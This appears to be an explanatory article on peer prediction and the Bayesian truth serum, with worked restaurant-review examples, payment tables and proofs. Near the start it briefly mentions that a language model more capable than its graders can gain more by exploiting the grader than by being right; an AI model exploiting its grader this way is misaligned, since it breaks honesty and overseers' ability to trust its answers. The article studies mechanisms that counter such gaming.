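# Peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and eliciting truth without verification

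## The problem of rewarding answers that cannot be checked

Peer prediction is a family of scoring methods that reward people, or AI models, for honest answers when nobody can check the answers. The organizer asks several respondents the same question, compares their answers, and pays them by a formula under which they earn the most by telling the truth. The idea comes from economics and computer science. Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) and Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) started most of the later work. The second paper, published in a journal in 2005, gave the field its name. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, by Frongillo and Waggoner, also uses a more exact name, information elicitation without verification.

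Most ways of paying for accuracy rely on ground truth, a correct answer that the payer learns independently of the reports. A weather forecaster's pay, for example, can depend on tomorrow's weather. Many questions have no ground truth that the payer can use this way. Two diners may judge the same meal by different standards, and Faltings, in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, treats such opinions as having no single true value. Private behaviour has a true value, but only the respondent knows it. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a drug trial that asks participants whether they drank alcohol. For image labelling and similar piecework, the payer could check every answer, but that would take about as much effort as doing the work. Forecasts about the distant future resolve too late for the payment to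 motivate anyone.

Lehmann adds a case in which the event itself prevents payment. An expert who collects her fee at the end of the quarter, and only if the firm still exists, should report a zero risk of bankruptcy whatever she believes. Forecasts of a global catastrophe have the same problem. Even a public outcome may not help if the person giving the rating can determine it. Miller and colleagues mention an admissions committee member whose veto guarantees that the outcome will agree with her negative rating. Other questions are too hard for the evaluator to judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) starts with language models that are more capable than the people or weaker models grading them, so that a model can gain more by exploiting the grader than by being right.

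When any of the answers can be checked, scoring people on those answers is better than comparing them with their peers. Lehmann gives the example of ten scientific studies, one of which somebody may later replicate. If the payer scores a forecaster on whichever study is replicated, her best policy is to be truthful about all ten, whatever the other forecasters do. Peer comparison cannot guarantee this, because her payment depends on what her peers say.

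People often answer harmless questions honestly, but they can have reasons not to. Forming an opinion takes effort, and Miller and colleagues note that raters also like to be nice and may fear retaliation. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, imagine a diner who has a reason to hide a good experience because praise might make the restaurant crowded. A flat fee for answering doesn't counter these motives because it pays the same for any answer.

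### A restaurant and its visitors

Suppose a guide wants to know what visitors think of a restaurant. The restaurant is either good or bad, and it is good with probability 0.8. At a good restaurant, a visitor has a "high" experience with probability 0.8 and a "low" one otherwise. At a bad restaurant, the probability of a high experience is 0.3. Given the restaurant's quality, visitors' experiences are independent of one another. The guide never learns the quality.

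A visitor's signal is what she privately observes, high or low. Her report is what she tells the guide, and it may differ from her signal. Her peer is another visitor, whose report the guide uses to score hers. All the visitors start from the same probabilities (the 0.8, the 0.8 and the 0.3 above), an assumption called a common prior. Witkowski and Parkes think this strong assumption is unreasonable in practice, and they designed a variant that avoids it by questioning each visitor both before and after the visit.

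What should a visitor believe about her peer? Before any visit, the chance that the peer has a high experience is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

Now let the visitor have a high experience herself. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the restaurant is good: the chance of "good and high", 0.64, divided by the chance of "high", 0.70, which comes to 0.914. Her belief about the peer becomes

0.914 × 0.8 + 0.086 × 0.3 = 0.757.

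After a low experience the probability that the restaurant is good falls to 0.16 / 0.30 = 0.533, and her belief about the peer becomes

0.533 × 0.8 + 0.467 × 0.3 = 0.567.

After one bad meal at a restaurant with a good reputation, the visitor thinks less of it, but she still believes it is slightly more likely to be good than bad and expects the next visitor to enjoy it.

A strategy is a rule for what to report after each possible signal. A set of strategies, one for each visitor, is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium (here, simply an equilibrium) if nobody expects to gain by changing only her own strategy. The equilibrium is strict if anyone who did so would expect to lose. Under a flat fee, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is every other set of strategies, including dishonest ones. A designer therefore wants a payment that makes honesty a strict equilibrium.

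### Paying for a probability

The main tool for this is the proper scoring rule, which comes from forecasting. It pays a forecaster for a stated probability, and her expected payment is highest when she states the probability she believes. *Proper Scoring Rules & Peer Prediction* (Witkowski, 2015) begins with a natural attempt that fails, which is to pay her y dollars if the event happens and 1 − y if it does not, where y is her stated probability. If she believes the probability is 0.6, her expected payment is 0.4 + 0.2y, which is highest when she states 1.

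The quadratic rule removes the temptation to exaggerate. For a forecast that gives each possible outcome k the probability p(k), and an actual outcome o, it pays

S(p, o) = 2p(o) − Σ p(k)²,

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. The first term rewards probability placed on what happened. The second charges for concentration, and the charge is largest for a forecast of complete certainty. Take the same forecaster, who believes in rain with probability 0.6. If she says 0.6, she earns 1.2 − 0.52 = 0.68 when it rains and 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28 when it stays dry, or 0.52 on average. If she claims certainty, she earns 1 or −1, and by her own lights the average is 0.20. In general, with two outcomes, someone who believes p and says q gives up 2(p − q)² in expectation, an amount that Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, list as the rule's measure of error. It is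 zero only for the truth.

A proper scoring rule needs an outcome, though, and the guide has none. All it has is the other visitors' reports.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme, called output agreement, is to pay a visitor whenever her report matches her peer's. The ESP Game of 2004 used this scheme, showing two strangers the same image and giving them points when they typed the same word. The game collected labels for more than a hundred million images, according to Waggoner and Chen's *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (2013).

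In the restaurant it fails. Let the guide pay $1 for a match, and let the peer be honest.

| Visitor's own experience | Chance that the peer says "high" | Expected pay for "high" | Expected pay for "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.757 | $0.757 | $0.243 |
| Low | 0.567 | $0.567 | $0.433 |

The visitor with the low experience does better by lying, and wanting the dollar is reason enough to do it. Her peers can make the same calculation. If they all say "high" whatever their experience, every pair agrees and each visitor collects $1, instead of the $0.66 that honest visitors would average. The guide would then contain only praise, even for a bad restaurant where seven visitors in ten have a low experience.

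Output agreement makes honesty an equilibrium when participants, whatever signal they receive, think their peer most likely received the same one. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) call this condition strong diagonalization in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*. In the restaurant example, with the other numbers unchanged, it holds when the prior probability of "good" is between 0.2 and 0.7. Above 0.7, disappointed visitors have an incentive to say they were pleased, and below 0.2, pleased visitors have an incentive to say they were disappointed. Witkowski gives an example of the second case, in which a guest has a high experience at a hotel that is probably bad. She believes the next guest will say "high" with probability 0.46, so if a match pays $2, she expects $0.92 from honesty and $1.08 from lying.

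Even if a product has no strong reputation, a buyer who has a bad experience can expect the next buyer to have a good one, as long as good experiences are common. In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be either of two types, and buyers have good experiences with the better type 85% of the time and with the worse type 45% of the time. After a bad experience, a buyer still puts the probability that the next buyer will have a good one at 0.54.

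Changing the question sometimes helps. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) asks respondents only to compare items, and assumes that an honest comparison is more likely to match a peer's than to contradict it. When this condition holds, paying for agreement encourages honest answers. But the condition depends on what respondents know, so a designer cannot simply impose it.

Frongillo and colleagues found a further weakness by dropping the assumption that an experience is either high or low. In their model, a grader's impression of an essay is a number made up of a shared part and a private error, both normally distributed around zero. The designer asks graders to report "high" for anything above 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should then say "high", but she sees only about a 48% chance that her peer's impression is above 0.1, so she says "low". When graders like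 her switch, the working threshold rises, say to 0.13, and graders just above 0.13 then have the same reason to switch. Eventually everyone says "low" about every essay. Only a threshold of exactly zero avoids this, and the slightest error in it starts the same drift. The result assumes that graders keep adjusting to one another, which real graders may do slowly or not at all, but the drift is always toward everyone giving the same answer.

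According to Waggoner and Chen, the ESP Game collected common knowledge, meaning what all the players know, know that the others know, and so on. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that her partner will should type "lynx". This loss of detail is tolerable when labelling ordinary photographs, which largely explains why such a crude reward worked, but it makes the method a bad way to consult an expert.

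Players rewarded for agreeing may not even settle on the answer that common knowledge favours. Waggoner and Chen describe three situations, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The right answer is A in the first and B in the other two. One player can tell the first situation from the rest, so she always knows the right answer. Her partner can recognise only the third, so his honest answer is B in that situation and A in the other two. When she knows the answer is B, there is a 0.58 chance that his honest answer is A, so she says A too. Since she now always says A, he does best by always saying A as well. They agree every time, but their answer is wrong 60% of the time.

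### Correcting for the expected answer

A payment for agreement depends mostly on how common an answer was already expected to be, which puts the visitor with a low experience at a disadvantage if she reports it truthfully. Before her visit, she expected a peer to say "high" with probability 0.70 and "low" with probability 0.30. Her one meal raises the probability of "low" to 0.433, so she still expects "high" to be the more likely answer. But "low" is now almost one and a half times as likely as before, while "high" has dropped to about four fifths of its earlier probability. After a high experience, the changes go the other way. These changes capture everything she learns about the peer from her own experience, so a score meant to elicit that experience has to measure agreement relative to what people expected beforehand.

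The guide could pay for a match in inverse proportion to the answer's prior probability, as in the peer truth serum, a method Faltings describes. A match on "high" then pays 1/0.70, or $1.43, and a match on "low" pays 1/0.30, or $3.33. If her peer is honest, a visitor who had a low experience expects $1.44 for saying "low" and $0.81 for saying "high". After a high experience, she expects $1.08 for "high" and $0.81 for "low". Honesty now has the higher expected payment in both cases, even for a visitor who is sure that she is in the minority.

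The guide had to know the 0.70 to set those prices. Miller and colleagues assume that the guide knows the whole probability model. They use the model to turn each report into a forecast, which they grade with a proper scoring rule. In Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, respondents instead predict how common each answer will be.

All these methods require different signals to lead to different beliefs about what others will report, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. The restaurant example meets this condition because the two beliefs, 0.757 and 0.567, differ. The condition would fail if everybody already knew for certain that the restaurant was good. A visitor who had a bad meal would then conclude that she had been unlucky, and her belief about the peer would stay at 0.8. No payment based on the peer's report could give her a reason to answer differently from a visitor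 who had enjoyed the meal. In such a case, a constant report does at least as well as honesty, as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) states in a discussion of grading schemes.

Miller and colleagues show that for products that differ in quality, the condition fails only by numerical coincidence. It is less safe in other settings. Waggoner and Chen prove that no payment rule can guarantee strict honesty in every setting unless it uses knowledge of what the respondents know. Their proof uses the example of an expert among people who cannot distinguish cases that she can. Their reports are the same in all those cases, so her extra knowledge does not help her predict them. The drinker in the drug trial is in a similar position if his drinking gives no information about anyone else's. To get around this, Lehmann suggests scoring the side effects he reports against those reported by participants who claim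 to drink as much as he does. A false answer about alcohol would then put him in the wrong comparison group, where his own side effects are a poorer guide to what the others report.

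## Scoring a report by how well it predicts a peer's report

In the method that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, the guide turns a visitor's report into a forecast of her peer's report and pays her for the accuracy of that forecast, rather than for matching her peer. She only has to say "high" or "low", and the guide calculates the probabilities.

In the restaurant example, a report of "high" counts as a forecast that the peer will say "high" with probability 0.757, and a report of "low" as a forecast that the peer will say "high" with probability 0.567. The guide scores the forecast with the quadratic rule, treating the peer's report as the outcome. If both visitors say "low", for example, the first one's forecast gave "low" a probability of 0.433, so the score is twice 0.433 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, or 0.867 − 0.509 = 0.358.

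| Report | Score if the peer says "high" | Score if the peer says "low" | Expected score after a high experience | Expected score after a low experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.882 | −0.147 | 0.632 | 0.436 |
| "Low" | 0.624 | 0.358 | 0.560 | 0.509 |

A visitor with a low experience expects a score of 0.509 if she reports truthfully and 0.436 if she says "high". Unlike output agreement, the method gives her no reason to lie, because it already treats a report of "low" as a forecast that the peer will probably say "high".

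The proof that honesty is a strict equilibrium works for any number of answers. Write g(o | s) for the probability that a visitor with signal s gives to her peer having signal o, and suppose the peer is honest. If she reports a, she expects

Σ g(o | s) · S(g(· | a), o),

where the sum runs over the peer's possible signals. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only the forecast g(· | s) maximises this sum, and she submits that forecast by reporting a = s. By stochastic relevance, any other report submits a different forecast and earns strictly less. In the restaurant, where the two beliefs are 0.1905 apart, the quadratic rule makes the loss 2 × 0.1905² = 0.0726. Honesty is not the only equilibrium, since visitors who all say "high" regardless of their meals also have no reason to change.

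Other proper rules also work, such as the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. In the product example that Miller and colleagues use, a buyer with a bad experience expects a score of −0.69 for reporting truthfully and −0.75 for claiming a good one. The drawback is that the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

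Reviews usually arrive one at a time, and readers want to see each one immediately. The guide can update its model after each report and score each visitor against the next. After one "low", the probability that the restaurant is good drops from 0.8 to 0.533, and the next visitor's forecasts start from 0.533. But the last visitor has no successor to be scored against, so she has no reason to be honest. Her report then can't be used to score the visitor before her, who loses her reason to be honest too, and the problem spreads back to the first visitor. Miller and colleagues prevent this by withholding the last three reports until all are in and scoring those three visitors against one another in a ring.

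### Paying for effort and controlling the budget

Suppose visiting the restaurant and reporting on it costs a visitor $1. If she stays home and makes up a report, her best choice is "high", which has an expected score of 0.573. Visiting and reporting honestly raises her expected score to 0.595. The gain is only 0.0218, so each point must be worth about $46 to cover the cost of the visit. An honest report still has the highest expected score after this scaling, because every score is multiplied by the same positive number.

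At $46 a point, a visitor who says "high" when her peer says "low" owes the guide $6.74. Adding $6.74 to every payment removes the fine without affecting incentives, but the guide then pays an average of $34 for a dollar's worth of effort. The guide can pay less by adding or subtracting an amount that depends only on the peer's report, which the visitor cannot influence. Frongillo and Witkowski (2017), in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, use such shifts to get the strongest effort incentive from a fixed budget. In the restaurant example, the visitor then receives $11.85 when both say "high", $23.20 when both say "low", and nothing when they differ. The average payment falls to $9.30. With two possible answers, the method is therefore output agreement with a higher payment for the less expected match.

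With prices of $7.50 and $17.50, the guide pays even less. A visitor who stays at home expects $5.25 whichever answer she invents, and an honest visitor expects $6.25. Without fines, the guide cannot pay less. If effort costs c and the two possible beliefs about the peer differ by Δ, the average payment must be at least c + c/Δ. For a restaurant that is 99% certain to be good, Δ is only 0.0152, so the guide must pay an average of about $67 for the same dollar of effort. The method is therefore expensive when a product's reputation is already settled. When there are more possible answers, the lowest payments are harder to find by hand. Jurca and Faltings compute them automatically in *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments* and also build in some tolerance for error.

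Charging visitors to take part cuts the cost. With a fee of $5.25, someone who invents a report expects to gain nothing, and an honest visitor's expected payment, after the fee, just covers her dollar of effort. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) similarly requires that reporting without looking never have a positive expected reward. But the fee means that an honest visitor risks losing $5.25 if her peer had a different experience.

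The guide can balance its budget exactly if it has three visitors. It scores Ann's report against Bob's, Bob's against Carol's and Carol's against Ann's. Each visitor receives their own score and pays the next person's, so Ann pays Bob's score, Bob pays Carol's and Carol pays Ann's. Ann's incentives stay the same because Bob's score depends only on his and Carol's reports, so she cannot affect what she pays. But the arrangement suits reputation points better than money, because the average net payment is zero, which doesn't cover anyone's costs, and a visitor with poorer judgement than the others should expect to lose.

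All these calculations assume that visitors care only about their average payment. A visitor who dislikes risk may prefer a dishonest report with a steadier payment. Miller and colleagues suggest letting the score set her chance of winning a fixed prize, since anyone who maximises expected utility wants the highest chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) considers the related case of student graders who care more about their letter grade than the exact score behind it. It proposes a stronger standard, under which no other strategy can give a better chance than honesty of passing any score threshold.

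Larger payments can also outweigh an outside interest. If a good review is worth $5 to a friend of the owner, the friend will still report "low" after a bad meal as long as the guide pays more than $69 per point. But the guide has to guess how much the friend cares, and rates this high may lead other visitors to put in more effort than their reports are worth.

### When the designer's prior is wrong

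The guide pays the visitor for the forecast it computes from her report, which may differ from the one she would make herself. Under the quadratic rule, she does best by choosing the report whose forecast is closest to her own belief. The forecast is 0.757 if she reports "high" and 0.567 otherwise, so she should report "high" whenever she thinks the probability that her peer will do so is above the midpoint, 0.662.

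Suppose the restaurant has won a prize since the guide built its model, and visitors now think it is good with probability 0.95. After a low experience, a visitor still gives it a 0.844 chance of being good and expects her peer to say "high" with probability 0.722. The guide still uses 0.8, so it scores her report with its old forecasts. Her expected score is 0.550 if she truthfully says "low" and 0.596 if she says "high", so she does better by lying.

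If the rest of the model is right, honesty remains the best report as long as the visitors' prior is between about 0.50 and 0.90, so only a fairly large error would make another report better. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the prior from past ratings, by sorting earlier products according to the share of good ratings they received. That works for a site with a long record of honest ratings, but if earlier visitors inflated theirs, the guide's forecasts will be inflated too. Someone asking a question for the first time often has no record to use, as Zhang (2013) points out in *Beyond the Bayesian Truth Serum*.

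Respondents may also disagree with one another. Frongillo and Witkowski describe a health programme that asks people whether they have ever used illegal drugs. To apply the 2005 method in its original form, the programme might assume that every user thinks 40% of participants are users and that every non-user thinks 20% are. Under the quadratic rule, the dividing line is then 30%. A user who thinks the share is 25% does better by denying her drug use, because 25% is closer to the forecast attached to "no". Respondents' beliefs can differ, but every user's estimate must be above 30% and every non-user's below it.

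A respondent may know something besides her own opinion that helps predict her peer's report. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a review panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the organizer asks only for her own opinion, she may shade it towards theirs to improve the forecast. One remedy is to ask for a separate rating from each discipline's point of view. Another is to let respondents report their prior beliefs, preferably before they see the proposal. Asking the economist to forecast the next report would not help, because the organizer could not tell how much of the forecast came from her own opinion of the proposal.

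### What can be elicited from a single report

*Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* (Zhang and Chen, 2014) proves that without stochastic relevance, no mechanism can make honesty a strict equilibrium, even if the designer knows the prior and asks additional questions. As with the restaurant that everybody already knew to be good, different signals can lead to the same prediction of a peer's report, and extra questions do not change that.

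They also show that this is the only obstacle when the designer knows the prior and wants to learn each respondent's signal. Their generalised method scores each report as a forecast of all the other reports together, which can succeed where comparison with a single peer fails. Suppose two clerks each hold a random digit, 0 or 1, and a third person knows only whether the digits match. She learns nothing about either clerk's digit alone, so a score based on one clerk's report gives her no reason to be honest. But she does know which pairs of digits are possible. If the designer uses the quadratic rule to score her report as a forecast of the pair, she earns 0.5 for the truth and −0.5 for a lie.

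Zhang and Chen expect most real situations to meet the condition. That is plausible, but barely meeting it is not much use, as the $67 bill for the well-known restaurant shows.

Waggoner and Chen proved that no single payment rule works for every possible set of beliefs, so a designer has to know something about the respondents. Frongillo and Witkowski work out how much knowledge is enough when respondents answer one question and report only their signal. With two possible answers, any payment rule that can elicit both has a threshold, and a visitor says "high" if she thinks the probability that her peer will say "high" is above it. The threshold is 0.5 for output agreement, 0.662 for the quadratic rule and 0.70 for the peer truth serum. Honest visitors in the restaurant example put the probability of a "high" report from their peer at either 0.567 or 0.757, so any threshold between those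 numbers works. The designer needs to know only one such number, not the whole prior.

With three or more answers, the designer has to divide the possible beliefs into regions, one for each answer. Suppose a respondent believes her peer will give the three answers with probabilities 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. The designer cannot tell which signal led to that belief without some assumption about her. Frongillo and Witkowski prove that a payment rule can enforce a division exactly when the division is a power diagram. In a power diagram, each answer has a fixed point and a weight, and a belief belongs to the answer for which the squared distance from the belief to the point, minus the weight, is smallest.

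The regions of a power diagram have straight edges and no dents, so a region that contains two beliefs also contains every belief between them. If some visitors with a low experience believed 0.5 and others 0.8, while those with a high experience believed 0.7, no payment for a single report could make all of them honest. Frongillo and Witkowski also show that every payment rule of this kind is equivalent to the 2005 method with some choice of scoring rule and forecasts. A designer who wants to rely on weaker assumptions therefore has to collect more than one answer from each person. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) shows that, for designers with the same prior knowledge, reports on several similar questions can reveal information that reports on a single question cannot.

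Another option is to have respondents make predictions, as in Zhang and Chen's second mechanism. One visitor's report goes to another visitor, who forecasts what the remaining visitors will say. Part of both visitors' pay depends on the forecast's accuracy, so the first visitor wants the forecaster to have correct information and reports honestly. The forecaster does the updating that the guide did in the 2005 method, so the guide no longer needs to know the prior, though the visitors must still share one. The mechanism needs at least three people. It also needs a slightly stronger form of stochastic relevance, in which a change in the first visitor's report can change the forecast even though the forecaster already has her own signal.

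## Asking respondents to predict each other with the Bayesian truth serum

In the Bayesian truth serum (BTS), which Prelec published in 2004, every respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. For example, a restaurant guide would ask each visitor whether her experience was high or low and what percentage of visitors will say "high". Part of her pay depends on the accuracy of her prediction. The rest depends on whether her answer is more common than the visitors collectively predicted.

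### The two scores

Let x(k) be the share of respondents who give answer k. Let y(k) be the geometric mean of the shares they predict for it, which the guide finds by multiplying all n predictions together and taking the nth root. A respondent who gives answer a and predicts a share p(k) for each answer k receives

log [x(a) / y(a)] + Σ x(k) · log [p(k) / x(k)],

where the sum runs over all the answers and the logarithms are natural. The first term is her information score. It is positive when her answer is more common than predicted, even if few people give it. If 20% of visitors say "low" and the group predicted 10%, each of them earns log 2, or 0.69. The second term is her prediction score, a logarithmic scoring rule shifted so that a perfect prediction earns zero and any other prediction loses something.

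A designer can give the prediction score more or less weight. With equal weights, all the respondents' scores add up to zero whatever they report, so the guide can award them as points or add them to a fixed fee. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) shows that equal weights also remove a distortion in finite groups. A visitor's own prediction counts in the geometric mean, so she can make her answer look more surprising by predicting a low share for it. Her own answer counts in the actual share, so she also has a reason to predict a slightly higher share for that answer than she expects among the others. With equal weights the two effects cancel exactly, and her best prediction is what she believes about the other visitors.

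Under BTS, visitors supply the forecasts that the guide had to calculate from its model in the 2005 method. Honest visitors forecast 0.757 if they had a high experience and 0.567 if they had a low one. Lehmann points out that answers and predictions together imply the common prior. If h is the prior probability of a high experience, then h = 0.757h + 0.567(1 − h), which gives h = 0.70. The guide doesn't need to solve this equation, because the BTS formula compares the actual shares with the predictions directly.

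### Why people think others underestimate their answer

In *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, Prelec (2019) describes a respondent who treats her own opinion as a sample of one. Having an experience raises her estimate of how common it is, so she expects people with a different experience to underestimate how common hers is.

A visitor who had a bad meal expects 43.3% of visitors to say "low". She thinks the other 56.7% enjoyed their meal and will predict only 24.3% for "low", while those who had a bad meal will predict 43.3%, as she does. She therefore expects the average prediction for "low" to be about 32.5%. She thinks she is in the minority, but expects that minority to be larger than people predict. By the same calculation, a visitor who enjoyed her meal expects 75.7% to say "high" and the average prediction for "high" to be 71.1%.

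With more than two answers, this intuition can fail. If people hold opinion B only in populations where A is also common, someone who holds B may give a higher estimate of A's share than people who hold A do. The proof that the scoring rewards honesty doesn't depend on this intuition and covers such cases too.

In a very large group of honest visitors, the information scores depend only on whether the restaurant is good or bad. If it is good, 80% of them say "high". The geometric mean of the predictions for "high" is then 0.757 to the power 0.8 times 0.567 to the power 0.2, or 0.715, so the information score for "high" is log(0.8 / 0.715) = 0.113.

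| Answer | Score if the restaurant is good | Score if it is bad | Expected score after a high experience | Expected score after a low experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.113 | −0.723 | 0.04 | −0.28 |
| "Low" | −0.310 | 0.653 | −0.23 | 0.14 |

In a large group, one visitor's answer barely affects the shares or her prediction score, so her best answer depends only on the information score. Whether her meal was good or bad, her expected score is higher if she answers honestly. A visitor who honestly reports a bad meal at a good restaurant still loses 0.31, but she doesn't know that the restaurant is good when she answers.

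Under the 2005 method, a disappointed visitor did better by lying when the restaurant had won a prize that the guide's model didn't include. Under BTS, the guide doesn't need to know about the prize, because the visitors' predictions change along with their beliefs. The disappointed visitor now expects a score of 0.07 for telling the truth and −0.12 for lying.

### The proof

The logarithm of a geometric mean is an average of logarithms. The information score for answer a is therefore an average, over all the peers, of

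log [x(a) / g(a | s)],

where s is the peer's signal and g(a | s) is the share that this peer predicts for a. In a large honest group, x(a) is the probability of signal a in the actual state of the world. Bayes' rule turns the ratio into another one:

x(a) / g(a | s) = P(actual state | s and a) / P(actual state | s).

The right-hand side is the factor by which the probability of the actual state rises when someone who already has signal s also learns signal a. For example, a peer who enjoyed his meal gives a bad restaurant a probability of 0.086. If he also learned of one low experience, he would raise it to 0.247, 2.88 times as high. The actual share of "low" at a bad restaurant, 0.7, divided by his predicted share, 0.243, is also 2.88.

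If a respondent with signal t also knew her peer's signal s, her belief about the state would be P(· | s and t). Giving the answer a amounts to submitting the forecast P(· | s and a), which the logarithmic rule scores against the actual state. Because that rule is proper, her best forecast is her real belief, which she submits by answering t. This is true for every signal the peer might have, so it is also true on average. If different signals lead to different beliefs about the state, every other answer earns strictly less.

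The 2005 method also treated an answer as a forecast, but it scored the forecast against a peer's report. BTS treats the answer as a forecast of the state itself, which here is the restaurant's quality. The guide still never observes that quality, but in a large group the share of visitors giving each answer reveals as much about it as their experiences can.

With honest reports, the expected information score is the average amount by which a respondent's signal changes a peer's belief about the state, so it can't be negative, and it is zero if the signal would tell the peer nothing new. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, express this amount as the mutual information between the respondent's signal and the state, given one peer's signal. Mutual information measures how much knowing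 one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the restaurant example it is 0.071, and the average prediction score is −0.071. The argument assumes that peers are honest and doesn't cover what a group could score by coordinating on other answers.

### What weakens the incentive

The proof requires a very large group. For smaller groups, Prelec gives a second formula, which compares a respondent with each of the others and excludes both of them from the shares and the predictions. It also adds one imaginary answer of each kind to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Witkowski and Parkes show in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (2014), a corrected version of their 2012 conference paper, that this formula can reward lying in a group of three. In their example, a person with a high signal predicts that 76.4% will say "high". Each comparison leaves only one other person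 to count. If that person says "high", the imaginary answers lower the share from 100% to two thirds, so "high" looks less common than predicted. The person with the high signal expects a total score of −0.45 if she answers honestly and 0.30 if she says "low".

In the restaurant example, the same formula gives visitors who enjoyed their meal a reason to lie if the group has eight or fewer people. With nine or more, honesty is an equilibrium. But the required number depends on the prior, so anyone who chose BTS because they don't know the prior can't tell whether their group is large enough.

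Mytsyk and colleagues cite two further conditions from Prelec's paper under which the expected loss from lying shrinks towards zero. One is public knowledge of how common each answer is. If visitors are already 99% certain that a restaurant is good, a disappointed visitor's expected loss from lying is only about 0.045, compared with 0.42 if they are 80% certain. If a newspaper had just printed the exact percentage for each answer, the loss would be zero.

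The other condition is that people give the same answer for different reasons. One visitor may say "low" because the kitchen is bad, and another because a waiter spilled soup on him. The first expects many other complaints and the second very few, so "low" does not represent a single belief about the state. A designer can sometimes split the answer in two, but only after finding out what the reasons are.

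BTS also assumes that respondents start from the same prior, though the designer needn't know it. Suppose only one visitor has heard about the prize, and everyone else's predictions come from the old prior of 0.8. After a bad meal, she expects an information score of −0.16 for saying "low" and −0.02 for saying "high", so she expects to score better by lying. Whatever her own meal was like, she thinks the other visitors underestimate how many people will say "high".

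*Peer truth serum* methods assume that respondents share a prior and limit how an observation may change it. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) objects to the BTS assumption that everyone with the same observation ends up with the same belief, and says it knows of no setting where that is reasonable. The BTS assumption is at least easy to check, because people who give the same answer should also make the same prediction. Lehmann notes that no study had reported this check, which is surprising because every BTS survey collects the data for it.

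*Simple bets to elicit private signals* (2021) adds that honesty under these methods depends on risk neutrality, and proposes asking about more than one item to relax the common-prior requirement. Prelec's theorem also applies only to respondents who have no interest in the result beyond their scores.

### A version for three or more people

In the robust Bayesian truth serum of Witkowski and Parkes, respondents answer the same two questions, but the method works for any group of at least three, as long as there are only two possible answers. It scores forecasts with a quadratic rule, scaled so that scores lie between 0 and 1. A forecast probability y that the peer will say "high" earns 2y − y² if she does and 1 − y² if she doesn't.

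Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have visited the restaurant. To score Ann, the guide starts from Bob's prediction of the share of "high" answers. It raises this number if Ann said "high" and lowers it if she said "low", in either case by the distance from Bob's prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so the result is always a valid probability. The guide then uses the quadratic rule to score the adjusted number as a forecast of Carol's answer, which gives Ann's information score. Ann's own prediction, scored against Carol's answer by the same rule, gives her prediction score.

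| Ann's experience | Bob's experience | Bob's prediction | Forecast if Ann says "high" | Forecast if Ann says "low" | What Ann would believe about Carol if she knew Bob's experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.757 | 1.000 | 0.514 | 0.783 |
| High | Low | 0.567 | 1.000 | 0.133 | 0.676 |
| Low | High | 0.757 | 1.000 | 0.514 | 0.676 |
| Low | Low | 0.567 | 1.000 | 0.133 | 0.423 |

In every row, the forecast that follows from Ann's honest answer is closer to her belief than the other forecast. For example, if both she and Bob had a high experience, her belief of 0.783 is 0.217 away from the honest answer's forecast of 1 and 0.269 away from the other forecast of 0.514. After a high experience, Ann expects an information score of 0.757 for honesty and 0.692 for lying. After a low one, she expects 0.719 for honesty and 0.567 for lying.

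This happens because Bob bases his prediction only on his own experience. Ann's experience would raise that prediction if hers was high and lower it if hers was low, so his number always lies between the two beliefs she might hold if she knew both experiences. When her belief is above his number, a step up from his number ends closer to her belief than a step down of the same size, even if the step up overshoots. Ann doesn't know what Bob experienced, but honesty is better in either case.

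The method depends on the quadratic rule because, unlike the logarithmic rule, it always gives the forecast closer to Ann's belief the higher expected score. In the table, "high" always produces a forecast of 1, so under the logarithmic rule Ann would then lose an infinite amount whenever Carol said "low". Similarly, in the original BTS, a respondent who predicts a share of 0 for an answer that somebody gives receives a score of minus infinity. Under the robust version, every total lies between 0 and 2, so nobody owes the guide money and the largest possible bill is known in advance.

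Small groups also let the guide score visitors three at a time and publish each group's reviews immediately, whereas with the original BTS the guide has to hold back the answers until the survey ends.

The restriction to two answers matters because real impressions often come in degrees. Frongillo and colleagues applied robust BTS to their model of essay graders, who all drifted to the same answer under output agreement. Under robust BTS, the graders drift instead to a threshold of zero, the average impression. Their reports are still informative, but they indicate whether an essay is better than average rather than answering the question the designer asked.

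Later methods work with small groups even when a question has more than two possible answers. Prelec lists one by Radanovic and Faltings that penalises differences between the predictions of people who gave the same answer, so it depends heavily on the assumption that these people share the same beliefs. Another, choice matching, pays a respondent partly for the accuracy of her own prediction and partly for the average accuracy of predictions by people who gave the same answer. Answering honestly groups her with the people whose predictions she has most reason to trust. According to Prelec, choice matching needs no common prior and is easy to explain to respondents, which is true of few of these methods.

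### Why the score uses logarithms

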